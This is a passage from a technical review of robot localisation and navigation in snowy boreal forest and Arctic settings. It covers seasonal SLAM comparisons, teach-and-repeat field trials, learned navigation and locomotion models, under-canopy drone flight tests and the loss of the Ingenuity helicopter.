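Correct loop closures can greatly reduce drift. ORB-SLAM3 found 42 in 60 runs, and its average drift fell from 22 points above the baseline to half a point above it. The other programs gained little. 2Fast-2Lamaa improved by 0.2 points on average, but its largest improvement came on the Red loop, where it detected no revisits. The team attributes that improvement to the smoothing effect of the optimisation. cuVSLAM's path did not change, and KISS-SLAM, which adds loop closure to KISS-ICP, became slightly worse.

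### Finding a position in another season's map

To test localization in a stored map, the team built maps of Yellow and Orange from drives in June, October and January, then localized in each map using data from drives in August, November and March. The robot started within a metre of the map's origin and drove in the same direction along the same roads. As a control, each program also localized in a map made from the same recording. The test was deliberately hard because the programs could not update a map between seasons.

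Only five of the nine programs can use a stored map. The team measured drift and also recorded how much of each run remained when a program lost track of its position.

The lidar method 2Fast-2Lamaa did best. Its drift stayed close to its odometry results in nearly all combinations and exceeded 2% in only two, both involving winter. It stopped early in some tests on the November recording. The team suspects a software fault, because nothing unusual happened on that drive.

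WILN also completed most runs, but its position was not always correct. With winter data and a summer map, its drift reached 44.5%, or 89 m over a 200 m window. With March data and the January map, it lost the last 32% of the run, so even a map from the same winter did not guarantee a complete run.

Radar Teach and Repeat lost its place at the start whenever either the map or the new data came from winter, except with a summer map and winter data, when it kept its place for 10% of the route. It then switches to odometry for the rest of the drive, which keeps the vehicle moving but lets drift accumulate without correction from the map.

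**Cameras.** ORB-SLAM3 could find its starting position in maps from other drives, but always lost track within the first 100 m. It completed only one of the three control runs, failing in October when the sun caused lens flare during a sharp turn and in January when the robot climbed from the road onto a snowbank. cuVSLAM, which searches only near its assumed starting point, did not start in any run other than the controls.

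The camera programs failed even without a change from green ground to snow. When the map and the new data came from two summer drives down the same forest road, weeks apart, the programs found too few matching features.

Cameras had looked much better in an earlier test. In the dataset paper, Boxan and colleagues used a January map of the Yellow route, and ORB-SLAM3 had the lowest drift on four of nine dates. It drifted 0.9% on the October recording, while WILN's lidar software reached 46.5% after an error at an intersection that snowbanks had surrounded in January. But in that test ORB-SLAM3 could fall back on odometry and correct itself with loop closures from the current drive. The paper left open whether the low errors came from those corrections or from features that survived the change of season. The later test removed the fallback and ORB-SLAM3 lost track, which favours the corrections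 as the explanation.

The two tests also suggest different causes for WILN's errors. After the later test, the team attributed the largest errors mainly to snow in the new data rather than in the map. In the earlier test, errors were about as large either way, reaching 46.5% with the January map and 43.4% with January data in other maps. Fresh snow mattered less than snowbanks. A late November recording, made after a storm left 40 cm of snow, produced drift of no more than about 5%, whether used as a map or as new data.

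### A disagreement about forest corridors

*Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests*, an earlier paper from the same group, described a different weakness in lidar localization, a "forest corridor effect" on narrow trails. The software can use dense trees on both sides to tell how far left or right the vehicle is, but its position along the trail is harder to determine because the trees look much the same a metre farther on. When the researchers shifted recorded scans forwards and backwards along the trail, the mismatch with the map changed little. In use, the estimated position sometimes jumped forward by up to half a metre.

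In the year-long recordings, the team saw no major effect of this kind from snow-covered trees. Both results may be right. The earlier lidar had 32 beams, too few to distinguish individual branches, whereas the newer one had 128 and captured both the nearby ground and the treetops. The earlier study also found a much weaker effect on wide forest roads than on narrow trails, and the seasonal comparison used only routes that are mostly wide roads. Neither study tested both lidars on the same narrow trail, so it is unclear whether more beams would solve the problem there.

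### How far the results carry

The team chose wide roads to support its satellite reference, but a supply vehicle would need its other sensors most on narrow, overgrown trails, which are the hardest to include in such a study. The main comparisons come from one robot at one site, with only a few drives per season. The winter change from wheels to tracks also affects the baseline's drift.

The team kept each program's original settings unless the program failed on the easy Red loop, in which case they did a limited search for better ones. The results therefore show how existing software performs in a boreal forest with little tuning, not the best each sensor could achieve there. WILN had an advantage because the Laval group had developed and tuned it in the same forest. Some failures were unrelated to the surroundings. For example, WILN's only failure in the odometry test occurred because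 a number in the inertial data grew too large for its storage format.

Replaying the data offline also let the programs process every image and scan in order, however long it took. The computer for DROID-SLAM had 48 GB of graphics memory, but the team still had to adjust DROID-SLAM's settings to fit the longest drive.

The recordings provide little evidence about learned models. DROID-SLAM is the only one of the nine programs the team describes as a neural network, and nobody retrained it on forest or snow. Most of the other failures occurred in hand-designed methods, because a corner detector found no corners on snow, a similarity threshold was suited to a town, and stored maps no longer matched the ground.

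## Trials in which ground robots drove themselves through snow and forest

When researchers replay a recording, every program receives the same images and scans, however wrong its position estimate becomes. In a live trial, the controller uses that estimate to steer the vehicle. If the software places the robot half a metre too far to the left, the controller turns it to the right, and the next scan comes from a spot that the mapping drive never visited. One error can then lead to another, as in the learned policies that Ross and Bagnell analysed, even if the robot has no learned driving policy.

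The position error a vehicle can tolerate depends on the width of the route. The Laval group's robot is 1.5 m wide, so it has about 1.5 m to spare on each side in the middle of a 4.5 m ski trail, and 3.8 m on a 9.1 m forest road. A 2 m error could be harmless on the road but put the robot into the trees beside the trail.

### Fourteen repeats in five days

*Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* describes a week of teach-and-repeat trials at Forêt Montmorency in March and April 2021. A person drove a 590 kg tracked robot along a ski trail, a footpath and a forest road while an early version of the WILN software built a lidar map. The robot then followed the routes by itself at up to 1.5 m/s. It made 14 repeats, by day and night and in rain and snow, covering 18.8 km in just over seven hours.

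People had to intervene four times, or once every 4.7 km:

- On a night run, the battery ran out after 0.8 km of a 1.4 km route. Cold had reduced the capacity of its lead-acid batteries, and its tracks used more energy than wheels would have. The team recharged it from a generator and drove it back by hand.
- On the morning of a snowstorm, the robot twice failed to find its starting position at one end of the footpath. On the third attempt it succeeded and completed the whole 1.5 km.
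- That evening, on the same footpath, a large drift in the estimated position took the robot off the trail and into a tree.

Excluding the battery failure, the rate is one intervention per 6.3 km, although this estimate is imprecise because there were so few interventions. The task was also easier than a supply run. A snowmobile had packed the snow on the ski trail and footpath beforehand so that the robot would not get stuck. The software could not avoid obstacles, so the routes had to stay clear.

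Between failures, the robot followed the taught path with a median error of 7.5 to 8.8 cm, depending on the route. Errors grew in bends, and in the sharpest ones a tenth of them were about a metre or more. A one-metre error leaves only half a metre of clearance on the ski trail. According to the report, these errors came from a simple motion model that predicts fast turns poorly, and a faster robot could hit the trees.

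The path errors are calculated from the robot's own position estimates, so they measure steering well but may not reflect localization errors. The team had set up surveying instruments to measure the true position, but the tripods sank several centimetres into the snow, which made the measurements useless.

### Settled snow, falling snow and failed starts

The researchers found that settled snow impaired localization. They found no correlation between falling snow and localization accuracy, although they had expected falling snow to reduce it. To measure the effect of settled snow, they calculated the percentage of points in each scan that lay within 0.5 m of a point in the stored map. On the footpath, the median was 97% on the evening before the snowstorm, 91% during the run with the failed starts, and 97% again the next morning.

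The median overlap fell by only six points, but overlap fell much further around the cabin where the robot had to start, because fresh snow had changed the slope of the ground. Iterative closest point also needs a roughly correct initial position, and the cabin lacked the visual markers that provided a good one at the other end of the route.

After one failed start, the robot headed for the trees and was 2.25 m off the path when a person stopped it. The software had a rule to stop the robot if it strayed too far, but the rule used the robot's estimated position, which probably explains why it did not prevent the error.

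Overlap alone does not predict failure. Near the garage at the other end, the overlap kept falling during the week as ploughing raised the snowbanks and somebody parked a large truck. The robot never lost its position there because the buildings still provided enough fixed surfaces. In deep woods, the ground makes up more of what the lidar can match.

The finding about falling snow applies to moderate snowfall, since the week included no blizzard. All three localization failures happened on the same day, when snow was both falling and settling, so the evidence that falling snow was harmless comes from the accuracy of the successful drives. The scan overlap links the failed starts to settled snow, but the report does not establish whether falling or settled snow caused the drift that ended in the tree.

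### Repeating routes after weeks and months

In autumn 2021, the team tried the same maps again. The robot completed the ski trail and the forest road using maps that were 209 days old, although a person had to steer it around concrete blocks that forest staff had since placed on the road. On the footpath, it again had trouble starting, then got stuck in the thawed mud pit. Better localization would not have helped with the blocks or the mud, which were new hazards on a correctly mapped route.

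Those attempts used winter maps on bare ground. In March 2025, the group tried the opposite, repeating earlier drives when the snow was deep. The Blue route, which it used for this test, starts beside a building and then leaves a ploughed area for unploughed forest road. In one day, the robot tried to repeat drives from 4, 44 and 113 days earlier with each of two programs, one using lidar and the other radar.

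The lidar failure among the three-metre snowbanks occurred with the 113-day-old drive. To restore localization, Boxan and colleagues discarded every return from less than 1.5 m above the sensor, or 2.6 m above the ground. They caution that this filter may not work well with a lidar that has a narrower vertical view. For example, if the highest beam points 15° upwards, it hits a tree 10 m away at 2.7 m above the sensor, so only 1.2 m of the tree would remain after filtering.

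This remedy does not work for radar because radar scans a single plane. The radar program also relies on the robot tilting as it did on the taught drive. Snow that builds up afterwards changes the tilt, so a radar map can become outdated even if no trees have fallen.

The trial showed these weaknesses, but it covered only one route on one day, so it gives no reliable failure rate for either method or for the three intervals.

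### When the same command moves the robot differently

Both programs also had problems that began with the tracks. On snow, the robot moved differently from the motion model's prediction. The software starts matching from that prediction, so unexpected slip can cause localization errors, which then lead to wrong steering.

If trunks stand 1 m apart along a trail and slip makes the predicted position 60 cm too far ahead, each trunk in the new scan appears 60 cm from its true counterpart in the map but only 40 cm from the next trunk. A method that pairs nearest neighbours will start with the wrong pairs and must rely on irregularities in the surroundings to correct them.

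Sharp turns were the hardest manoeuvre in the March trial. The tracks had less grip than on hard ground, so they had to rotate faster and use more energy. In an article from Université Laval, Pomerleau explains that the controller has to be recalibrated at every deployment because grip changes on snow and ice. A research team can do that before a short trial, but a supply vehicle may cross packed snow, loose snow and ice on one journey, so it would have to adjust while driving.

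In some snow, no steering correction helps. A better position estimate would not have freed the Montmorency robot the 62 times it became partly stuck, or given its wheels grip in the wet April snow.

A person was driving on most of the year's runs and could rock a stuck robot back and forth until it came free. The path-following controller from 2021 set the forward speed mainly from the distance left to the end of the route and did not react when the robot stopped moving, so it could have kept spinning the tracks. When the researchers drove that robot by hand through 0.7 m of uncompacted snow, turning made it sink deeper, and they had to back up to pack the snow beneath it.

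The 2024–25 campaign also included 20 collisions. Eighteen were minor, mostly with boulders and small trees. The other two, with a gate and a signpost, stopped the robot abruptly. Boxan and colleagues saw no direct effect on localization, but they recommend placing sensors out of reach of such impacts. Because people did most of the driving, the collisions and immobilizations show what the autonomous software would have to avoid or recover from, but not how often it would fail.

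### Sea ice and a blizzard in Nunavut

Norlab's *Challenges of the Arctic for Robotic Systems* reports on a March 2026 deployment at Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, beyond the tree line. The Laval laboratory joined Canada's military research agency, Defence Research and Development Canada, there in temperatures from −25.9 °C to −53 °C. The team mounted a rack of sensors on three vehicles in turn and collected 6.9 hours of data in settings that included sea ice, ice fields and ice roads.

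One of the vehicles, Beonyx, completed an autonomous run on sea ice at night, under a moderate aurora, without anyone intervening. It followed waypoints using a system called Shared 3D World. A camera would have had little to recognise apart from the vehicle's own tracks. Norlab considers the run a sign that geometry-based navigation can work where visual landmarks are missing.

The run is weak evidence of how reliable such navigation is. The account omits the distance, speed and position error, as well as whether satellite positioning contributed, which would be easier on open ice than in forest. A two-metre error that would drive a robot into a tree on the ski trail might not matter on open ice, so the lack of an intervention does not show that localization was accurate.

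Another vehicle carried the sensors through a blizzard. Blowing snow made the camera images nearly unusable and filled the lidar scans with airborne particles, and the changing conditions disrupted mapping and localization. The 2021 finding that falling snow did little harm therefore does not extend to blizzards. Moderate snowfall had left enough of the forest visible, but a blizzard on open ground can hide the few visible features. The test did not show whether a vehicle could have driven itself through the blizzard.

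The third vehicle shook so much on the ice roads that the team had to secure loose screws and other parts. The researchers saw ice crystals floating in the early morning air but do not yet know whether these disturb lidar. They have yet to report how the aurora affected the sensors and satellite positioning.

### Pretrained navigation models on a snowy car park

The Laval group's lidar software is hand-tuned. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) instead put learned models in control of a robot on snow. They used released models without further training (a zero-shot test). The models had learned by imitating recorded human driving. Two of them, GNM and ViNT, were trained on 70 and 80 hours of it, respectively.

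The method resembles teach and repeat with pictures. A person drives the route while the robot stores camera images at regular intervals. When the robot later drives alone, the model estimates how far the current view is from the stored images, takes the closest one as the robot's place on the route, and outputs points to drive towards. The run ends when the model identifies the current view as the goal.

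The test route crossed 19 m of a snowy car park. A small tracked robot made three runs with each of four models. The researchers tested a fifth model, CrossFormer, only indoors.

| Model | Average distance driven | Average distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GNM | 19.8 m | 1.1 m |
| NaviBridger | 16.7 m | 4.8 m |
| ViNT | 12.6 m | 10.0 m |
| NoMaD | 9.9 m | 10.8 m |

ViNT and NoMaD stopped early because they misidentified another view as the goal. All four models signalled arrival in all three runs, so counting those signals as successes would have given a score of 100%. GNM, the simplest of the four designs, came closest to the goal.

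The early stops were not caused by an outdated map, because the stored images also showed the snowy car park. But the snow may not have been the main cause. Guerrier and colleagues did not test the models in the same car park without snow, and similar mistakes occurred indoors. On a course with several similar doorways, NoMaD registered the goal in all five runs but ended an average of 8 m away from it.

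The team also measured how closely each final view resembled the goal image. Three of the four models scored better on snow than on the doorway course, which suggests that repeated features may degrade the models' performance more than winter conditions do. But weather and light could have affected the scores, and three runs per model are too few to confirm this. A supply vehicle may face both problems at once, since a snowy forest track is repetitive and unlike most training images.

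GNM did better than ViNT on snow but worse with altered images, so success under one kind of shift did not predict success under another. In a short indoor corridor, both models recognised the goal in every run. When the researchers added motion blur or sun flare to the stored images, GNM recognised it in three of six runs and ViNT in five of six.

### A walking robot that learned to discount misleading depth readings

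A learned controller can do well in snow if its training includes the errors that snow causes. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a controller this way for ETH Zurich's four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. The robot builds a map of ground height from its lidar or depth cameras, and the controller uses the heights around each foot.

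Snow has so little visible texture that the stereo cameras sometimes left the robot's height map empty. In other cases the map showed the top of the snow, although the robot's feet sank below it. When the feet slip, the estimate of the robot's position also becomes less accurate, which puts new height readings in the wrong place on the map.

The training took place entirely in simulation:

1. A "teacher" controller learned by trial and error to walk at a commanded speed over random terrain. It had access to the exact shape of the ground and its friction.
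2. A "student" controller received only what the real robot can measure, and the researchers corrupted its height readings. In 60% of training episodes they added ordinary noise. In 30% they shifted the readings for each foot, as soft ground or drift would. In the remaining 10% the noise was strong enough to make the readings worthless.
3. The student learned to copy the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain from its flawed measurements.

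The researchers also shifted the heights of whole patches of ground to imitate vegetation and deep snow. As in DAgger, they collected training examples while the student was in control.

Inside the student, a network combines leg and body measurements, height readings and a memory of recent steps. It uses them to calculate a gate α, with values between 0 and 1, that controls how much of the height information gets through. In simplified form,

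terrain estimate = estimate from all inputs and memory + α × features from the height readings

If a foot sinks through a surface that the map showed as solid, the network can lower α and rely more on measurements from the legs. It learned when to do this without a hand-written rule, because relying on wrong heights produced actions that differed from the teacher's.

Miki and colleagues tested this behaviour with a foam block that looked solid. The controller prepared to step onto it, then lowered its estimate of the ground height when the foot sank in, and kept the correction after the foot had left the block. With its sensors covered, the robot still climbed and descended two steps, but it hit the first step before lifting its feet higher and landed hard on the way down. Ignoring depth all the time would reduce the height the robot could climb. With working sensors, it reliably climbed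 steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier controller without them began to fail at 20 cm.

The robot did not fall in any outdoor deployment, including on snow-covered stairs. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes, close to a hiking planner's 76-minute estimate for a person, and stopped only for new batteries and a detached shoe. Overhead branches sometimes appeared in the height map as tall obstacles but did not stop the robot. The snow walks were demonstrations rather than a counted series of trials, so they do not provide a failure rate for a given depth or type of snow.

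The team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, held in tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces, used the same controller. Four robots there explored more than 1,700 m without a fall. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) extended the approach to a two-legged robot, again to help it cope with noisy terrain readings.

The controller places the robot's feet but does not choose its route. It can correct the height map only after a foot touches the ground, which is too late at a steep drop. Miki and colleagues warn that when the sensors cannot detect what lies past an edge, the controller treats the surface as continuing, and the robot may step off and fall.

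## Drone flights beneath trees and over snow

The walking robot ANYmal could correct its height map once a foot touched the ground, but a drone's first contact with an obstacle may be a crash. A UGV that loses its position can brake and wait, while a drone must keep estimating its own speed to hover in place, and under trees it may have no clear ground to land on.

### Short range, low weight and thin branches

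A drone that detects an obstacle ahead travels

v · t + v² / (2a)

before it comes to rest, where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s² (illustrative figures), it needs 0.4 m at 1 m/s, 2.8 m at 4 m/s and 7 m at 7 m/s. *Low-Latency Mapless ESDF Queries for MAV Reactive Collision Avoidance* (2026), which describes ten forest flights at up to 4 m/s, gives the usable range of its depth camera there as 5 m. A drone with that camera and the assumed braking could not stop in time from 7 m/s and would have to steer around the obstacle.

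Faster computing would help that drone little. Its median time from measurement to new plan was 15 milliseconds among bare trunks and 34 milliseconds among bushes and fine branches. At 4 m/s, it flies only 14 cm in 34 milliseconds.

Drones that fly between trees need light sensors, because a heavier sensor needs a bigger drone, which needs wider gaps. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that senses obstacles with ultrasound, using milliwatts of power. Its success rate was 90.9% in sparse forest, 77.3% at medium density and 85.7% in dense forest. Success did not fall steadily with density, possibly because trees reflect less of the sound than smooth indoor obstacles do and their shapes vary between sites.

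Thin branches are hard for depth cameras to detect because they cover so few pixels. With a focal length of 400 pixels, a trunk 30 cm wide spans 40 pixels at 3 m, while a 5 mm twig spans less than one. A stereo camera must find the same twig in both images to measure its distance, and if it fails, the map shows free space where the twig is.

### Repeated flights in Finnish forest

Many groups have shown a drone flying through a forest once, but the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute (FGI) has repeated such flights often enough to calculate success rates. In *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system*, Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten earlier studies with real forest flights and found success rates in only four, three of them from FGI.

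FGI has tested two camera drones, a lidar drone and a drone with learned navigation. *A Drone System for Autonomous Mapping Flights Inside a Forest* (Karjalainen, Hakala and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the first camera drone in January and February 2023. *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (Karjalainen, Koivumäki and colleagues, 2025) describes flights of the second, lighter camera drone in October 2023. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the drone with learned navigation.

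| System | Trees per hectare | Target speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First camera drone, snowy spruce | 1,650–2,380 | 1 m/s | 9 of 19 |
| Lighter camera drone | 650 | 1 m/s | 7 of 7 |
| Lighter camera drone | 2,000 | 1 m/s | 8 of 9 |
| Lidar drone, original software | 1,040 | 1 m/s | 10 of 15 |
| Lidar drone, original software | 1,040 | 2 m/s | 0 of 3 |
| Lidar drone, original software | 2,220 | 1 m/s | 6 of 15 |
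| Lidar drone, revised software | 1,040 | 1 m/s | 12 of 15 |
| Lidar drone, revised software | 1,040 | 2 m/s | 12 of 15 |
| Lidar drone, revised software | 2,220 | 1 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| Lidar drone, revised software | 2,220 | 2 m/s | 5 of 15 |
| Learned navigation, original | 2,220 | 1 m/s | 5 of 15 |
| Learned navigation, revised | 1,040 | about 1 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| Learned navigation, revised | 2,220 | about 1 m/s | 15 of 15 |
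| Learned navigation, revised | 2,000, with more thin branches | about 1 m/s | 12 of 15 |

The first camera drone failed most often because it detected small, dry branches late or not at all. About a second before one collision, its map showed empty space where the branches were. It did even worse in a park with leafless undergrowth, where it completed three of nine flights. Bare stems are thinner than leafy bushes, so winter may make undergrowth harder to detect even without snow. However, the team did not fly there in summer for comparison.

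The lighter drone also had trouble with thin spruce branches. They caused at least one emergency stop on every flight in the denser forest, and its only failed flight ended when it hit one. Its success rate was higher than the first drone's, but the difference doesn't show how much snow lowered the first drone's rate, because the computer, site and flight length also differed.

The lidar drone used published, hand-designed software. Its developers had used it to fly a drone about 60 m at a target speed of 6 m/s, in what looks from their pictures like sparse forest with few low branches. In the medium-density Finnish forest, the lidar drone failed on all three flights at 2 m/s, each within 20 m.

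The planner always took the shortest path to the goal. In dense forest, a small change in the map could move that path to the other side of a tree, so the drone zigzagged or hovered in place. On one flight it spent about six minutes in the same group of trees. When the controller couldn't find commands that kept the drone inside its safe corridor, it repeated the last valid ones, sometimes until the drone hit something. On five flights, a programming error that the original developers had not reported caused the planner to produce invalid numbers, and the flight controller switched off the motors.

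Karhunen and colleagues made the planner favour paths close to the previous one and made the drone stop when invalid numbers appeared. In the dense forest at 1 m/s, successes rose from 6 to 15 out of 15, and collisions with branches fell from 22 to 2. These changes required no new training data because the original failures came from hand-tuned assumptions and a bug.

Ten of the revised lidar drone's 16 failures began when air from its propellers lifted fallen leaves. The lidar registered the leaves as solid, and the software treated the drone as being inside an obstacle. Loose snow could have the same effect, since lidar also registers snowflakes, but these flights did not test that.

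The leaves also complicate comparing the speeds. In the dense forest, the number of successful flights dropped from 15 to 5 when the target speed doubled, but the leaves were moist during the slow flights and dry during the fast ones. Leaves caused five of the ten failures at 2 m/s. Unstable flight and direct collisions with trees caused the other five, so the leaves do not explain the whole drop.

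Del Col and colleagues tested a navigation system that compresses each depth image into 128 numbers. A network trained in simulation then estimates the probability of a collision for each of 256 short manoeuvres, and the drone picks a safe one that leads towards the goal. In a demonstration reported by its developers, the original version had completed a flight of about 60 m in another dense Finnish forest. In FGI's dense spruce stand, it succeeded in five of 15 flights.

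The revised version succeeded on all 15. FGI had fine-tuned the image encoder on simulated trunks and branches chosen to resemble Finnish forest, but it had also replaced the odometry, filled gaps in the depth images, added sideways motion, damped indecisive steering and sped up the computing, so we can't credit the improvement to retraining alone. FGI also added a separate geometric check because the network still sometimes produced unsafe manoeuvres in unfamiliar clutter. The check uses the same depth images, so it can also miss a branch that the camera misses.

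A drone that succeeds fifteen times in a row could have a true failure rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If failures are independent, even a drone that completes 95% of its 60 m flights would get through a kilometre of similar forest only about 42% of the time.

### Faster flights in more open forest

Earlier work in Zurich reached higher speeds than the Finnish flights. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) replaced the separate mapping and planning programs with one neural network that turned depth images directly into flight paths. Their drone flew in forests and over steep, snowy mountains. At an average of 7 m/s, it completed eight of ten runs, and both failures happened when an obstacle came into view late during a fast turn. At 10 m/s, the success rate was 60%, and most crashes happened near gaps less than a metre wide.

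Loquercio and colleagues noted that thick vegetation and textureless snow often produce depth images too noisy for conventional mapping. Their flights show that a learned system can tolerate such noise, at least over short courses. But Karjalainen and colleagues later described the Zurich test forests as relatively sparse, with few low branches.

Later drones have matched those speeds, mostly in single demonstrations. In *Neural-Primitive* (2026), a planner trained only in simulation flew a drone 60 m through forest with about 1,670 trees per hectare, reaching 6.1 m/s. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) reports flights towards a target 90 m away at a commanded maximum speed of 10 m/s. It also reports that a drone flown by a competing learned policy began to oscillate up and down, which periodically pointed its camera at the ground. The drone lost sight of its target and crashed.

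Larger models have not removed the problem. *AutoFly* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs flight commands. In a campus forest, the model reached its target in 55% of trials and collided in 35%. In an indoor laboratory, the figures were 60% and 30%, so the model did only slightly worse in the forest.

### Estimating height and speed over a uniform surface

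Camera drones usually track their own motion with visual-inertial odometry, which combines the movement of image features with the accelerations and rotations from the inertial unit. If a camera looks straight down from height h while the drone moves sideways at speed v, the features cross the image at

f · v / h

pixels per second, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f at 400, a drone at 5 m moving at 1 m/s and a drone at 10 m moving at 2 m/s both see the ground pass at 80 pixels per second. A single camera therefore measures only the ratio of speed to height.

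The inertial unit can separate the two because it measures changes of speed in absolute units, but in steady flight the speed changes little. A stereo camera can measure height directly, but less precisely as the drone climbs. With lenses 5 cm apart and a matching error of half a pixel, the error is about 10 cm at a height of 2 m and 3.6 m at a height of 12 m.

Both methods need features on the ground. Smooth snow may have none, which leaves the drone with only its inertial unit to estimate its motion. If its tilt estimate is wrong by 1°, the software interprets part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of 0.17 m/s². After ten seconds, the estimated speed is wrong by 1.7 m/s and the position by 8.6 m. The controller tilts the drone to cancel this apparent motion, which makes the drone drift.

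Forest has many more visual features for the camera to track, even in winter. In January 2024, FGI researchers carried the lighter drone by hand through a snowy spruce forest on looping walks of 240 m and 340 m. The odometry software recognised places from earlier in the same walk, matching 20 pairs of images on the shorter route and 4 on the longer. When the researchers let it use more closely spaced features, the matches rose to 82 and 63, although the extra computing might be too slow for flight. The researchers revisited each place on the same day, so the test does not show whether the software would recognise the forest in another season.

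On three of the 19 flights in snowy spruce a year earlier, the odometry became unstable, twice during take-off and once in mid-flight. It had stayed stable at the two sites where the team had flown earlier that winter, so Karjalainen and colleagues could not rule out either the surroundings or a hardware fault as the cause.

### The last flight of Ingenuity

The best-documented loss of a drone over featureless ground happened on Mars. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, built for up to five test flights, took off on its 72nd flight on 18 January 2024 for a short vertical hop. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), it climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began to descend 19 seconds after takeoff. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough surface features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was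 on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

Ingenuity estimated its speed with a downward-facing camera. Its designers had expected flat, pebbly ground, but its mission ended among steep, nearly smooth sand ripples. NASA JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) includes a picture from the helicopter's seventieth flight of similar terrain, which had already proved difficult to track. The investigators think navigation errors most likely made it land with a high sideways speed, strike the slope of a ripple, and pitch and roll so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

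The investigators had no witnesses and no flight recorder, and they consider other scenarios possible. According to SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told a scientific meeting that the root cause was bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

Sand is comparable to snow in one respect, because a program that estimates speed by tracking features on the ground will lose that estimate over any surface without them. It needs the estimate most during landing. In both cases a hand-designed program is used over ground its designers did not plan for, so the failure provides little evidence about learned models.

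Drone flights on Earth differ from Ingenuity's on Mars in other ways. Snow can overexpose the image, and drifting snow may create false features that move with the wind. A drone on Earth can carry a satellite positioning receiver or a lidar to replace the measurement the camera fails to provide, and a nearby pilot may be able to take over. Under trees, a forward-facing camera also has trunks in view, so Ingenuity's accident resembles a landing on a frozen lake or treeless tundra more than a flight through spruce forest.

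### Matching the view to satellite images

Above the trees, a drone without GNSS can limit drift in its position estimate by comparing its camera view with a stored satellite or aerial image. The software uses the drone's estimated height and tilt to redraw the view as if seen from directly overhead, then searches the stored image for the best match.

A change of season can break this match even when nothing on the ground has moved. Suppose that in a summer image a forest has a brightness of 60 out of 255 and a lake has a brightness of 30. In winter the forest is at 50, but the lake, now frozen and covered in snow, is at 230. The lake is now brighter than the forest instead of darker, so a method that compares patterns of light and dark will score the correct location as a poor match. A method that relies on shapes can do better because the shoreline is still in the same place.

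A neural network can learn to recognize places by features that stay the same across seasons. In a common form of training, it receives images of the same places in different seasons and learns to give each image a short numerical description, called a descriptor. Training makes descriptors of the same place more similar to each other than to those of other places. Kinnari and colleagues, working in Finland, developed matching of this kind in *Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs* (2021) and extended it to large maps in *LSVL* (2022).

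A single image is rarely enough to locate the drone, because many patches of forest look alike. LSVL therefore combines a series of images in a point mass filter, which divides the map into a grid and gives every cell a probability. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on LSVL, explains the method. As the drone moves, the filter shifts the probabilities by the distance measured by odometry and spreads them slightly to allow for drift. It then multiplies each cell's probability by a score for how well the new image fits there, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

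The drone's position filter converges when one position stands out from the rest. The number of images this takes depends on how much better the true map cell fits each image than the wrong cells do. A map of 10 by 10 km with cells 10 m wide has a million cells, ignoring the drone's heading. If each image fits the true cell three times as well as a typical wrong one, the true cell becomes more likely than all the others combined after 13 images. If a change of season lowers that ratio to 1.2, it takes 76 images. With one image every 100 m, the drone would have to fly 1.3 km in the first case and 7.6 km in the second. If wrong cells fit better than the true one, more images increase the probability that the filter assigns to a wrong position.

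A smaller map would converge faster, but the thesis argues that the map has to cover the whole area of operation so the drone can recover from a localization failure. A drone that had drifted outside the map could never find the right cell.

Season-invariant descriptors still depend on distinctive terrain features. A wide snowfield or an unbroken forest may have no shoreline, road or clearing that distinguishes one cell from the next. A drone beneath the canopy, where the Finnish trials took place, can't see the outlines that a satellite image shows.

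### Ice on propellers and wings

Ice changes how a drone responds to its own commands. The thrust of a propeller is roughly

k · ω²

where ω is its rotation speed and k depends on the air and on the shape of the blade. Ice roughens and thickens the blade, which lowers k and increases the power needed to turn it. As an illustration, take a drone whose propellers can lift twice its weight. If ice cuts k by 30% and adds 5% to the weight, the propellers must turn 22% faster just to hover, and their maximum thrust falls to 1.33 times the weight. That leaves much less in reserve for gusts and sudden turns, and the higher power draw comes at a time when cold has already weakened the battery.

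Ice on a fixed-wing drone reduces the maximum lift the wing can produce. A 30% loss raises the minimum flying speed by about 20%, so an autopilot that holds the usual landing speed may stall the aircraft.

Iced propellers produce less force per command than the clean ones on which the controller was tuned. The controller can make up for an even, gradual loss by commanding more speed, as it would for extra cargo. Ice that builds up unevenly or breaks off one blade also tips or shakes the drone, and the vibration disturbs the inertial unit used to estimate position. Adapting the controller to the new value of k can restore accurate control only while the motors have thrust to spare.

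## Military development programmes, exercises and wartime reports

Researchers who test their own vehicle usually also choose the route. In the early 2000s, DARPA tested vehicles more strictly by having a separate group choose the terrain and run the tests. DARPA has since funded further off-road programmes, and armies now take drones and robots on large winter exercises. Accounts of these exercises cover harsher weather than most academic trials but contain far fewer numbers.

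### Blind tests in PerceptOR

PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics) paid several teams to develop vehicles that could cross open country with little help. In *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments*, Krotkov, Fish and colleagues (2007) describe six evaluations by testers independent of the developers. The teams could not rehearse and knew little about the courses in advance. The operators could not see a course until testing had finished, so they could not help the vehicle avoid a ditch that its sensors had missed.

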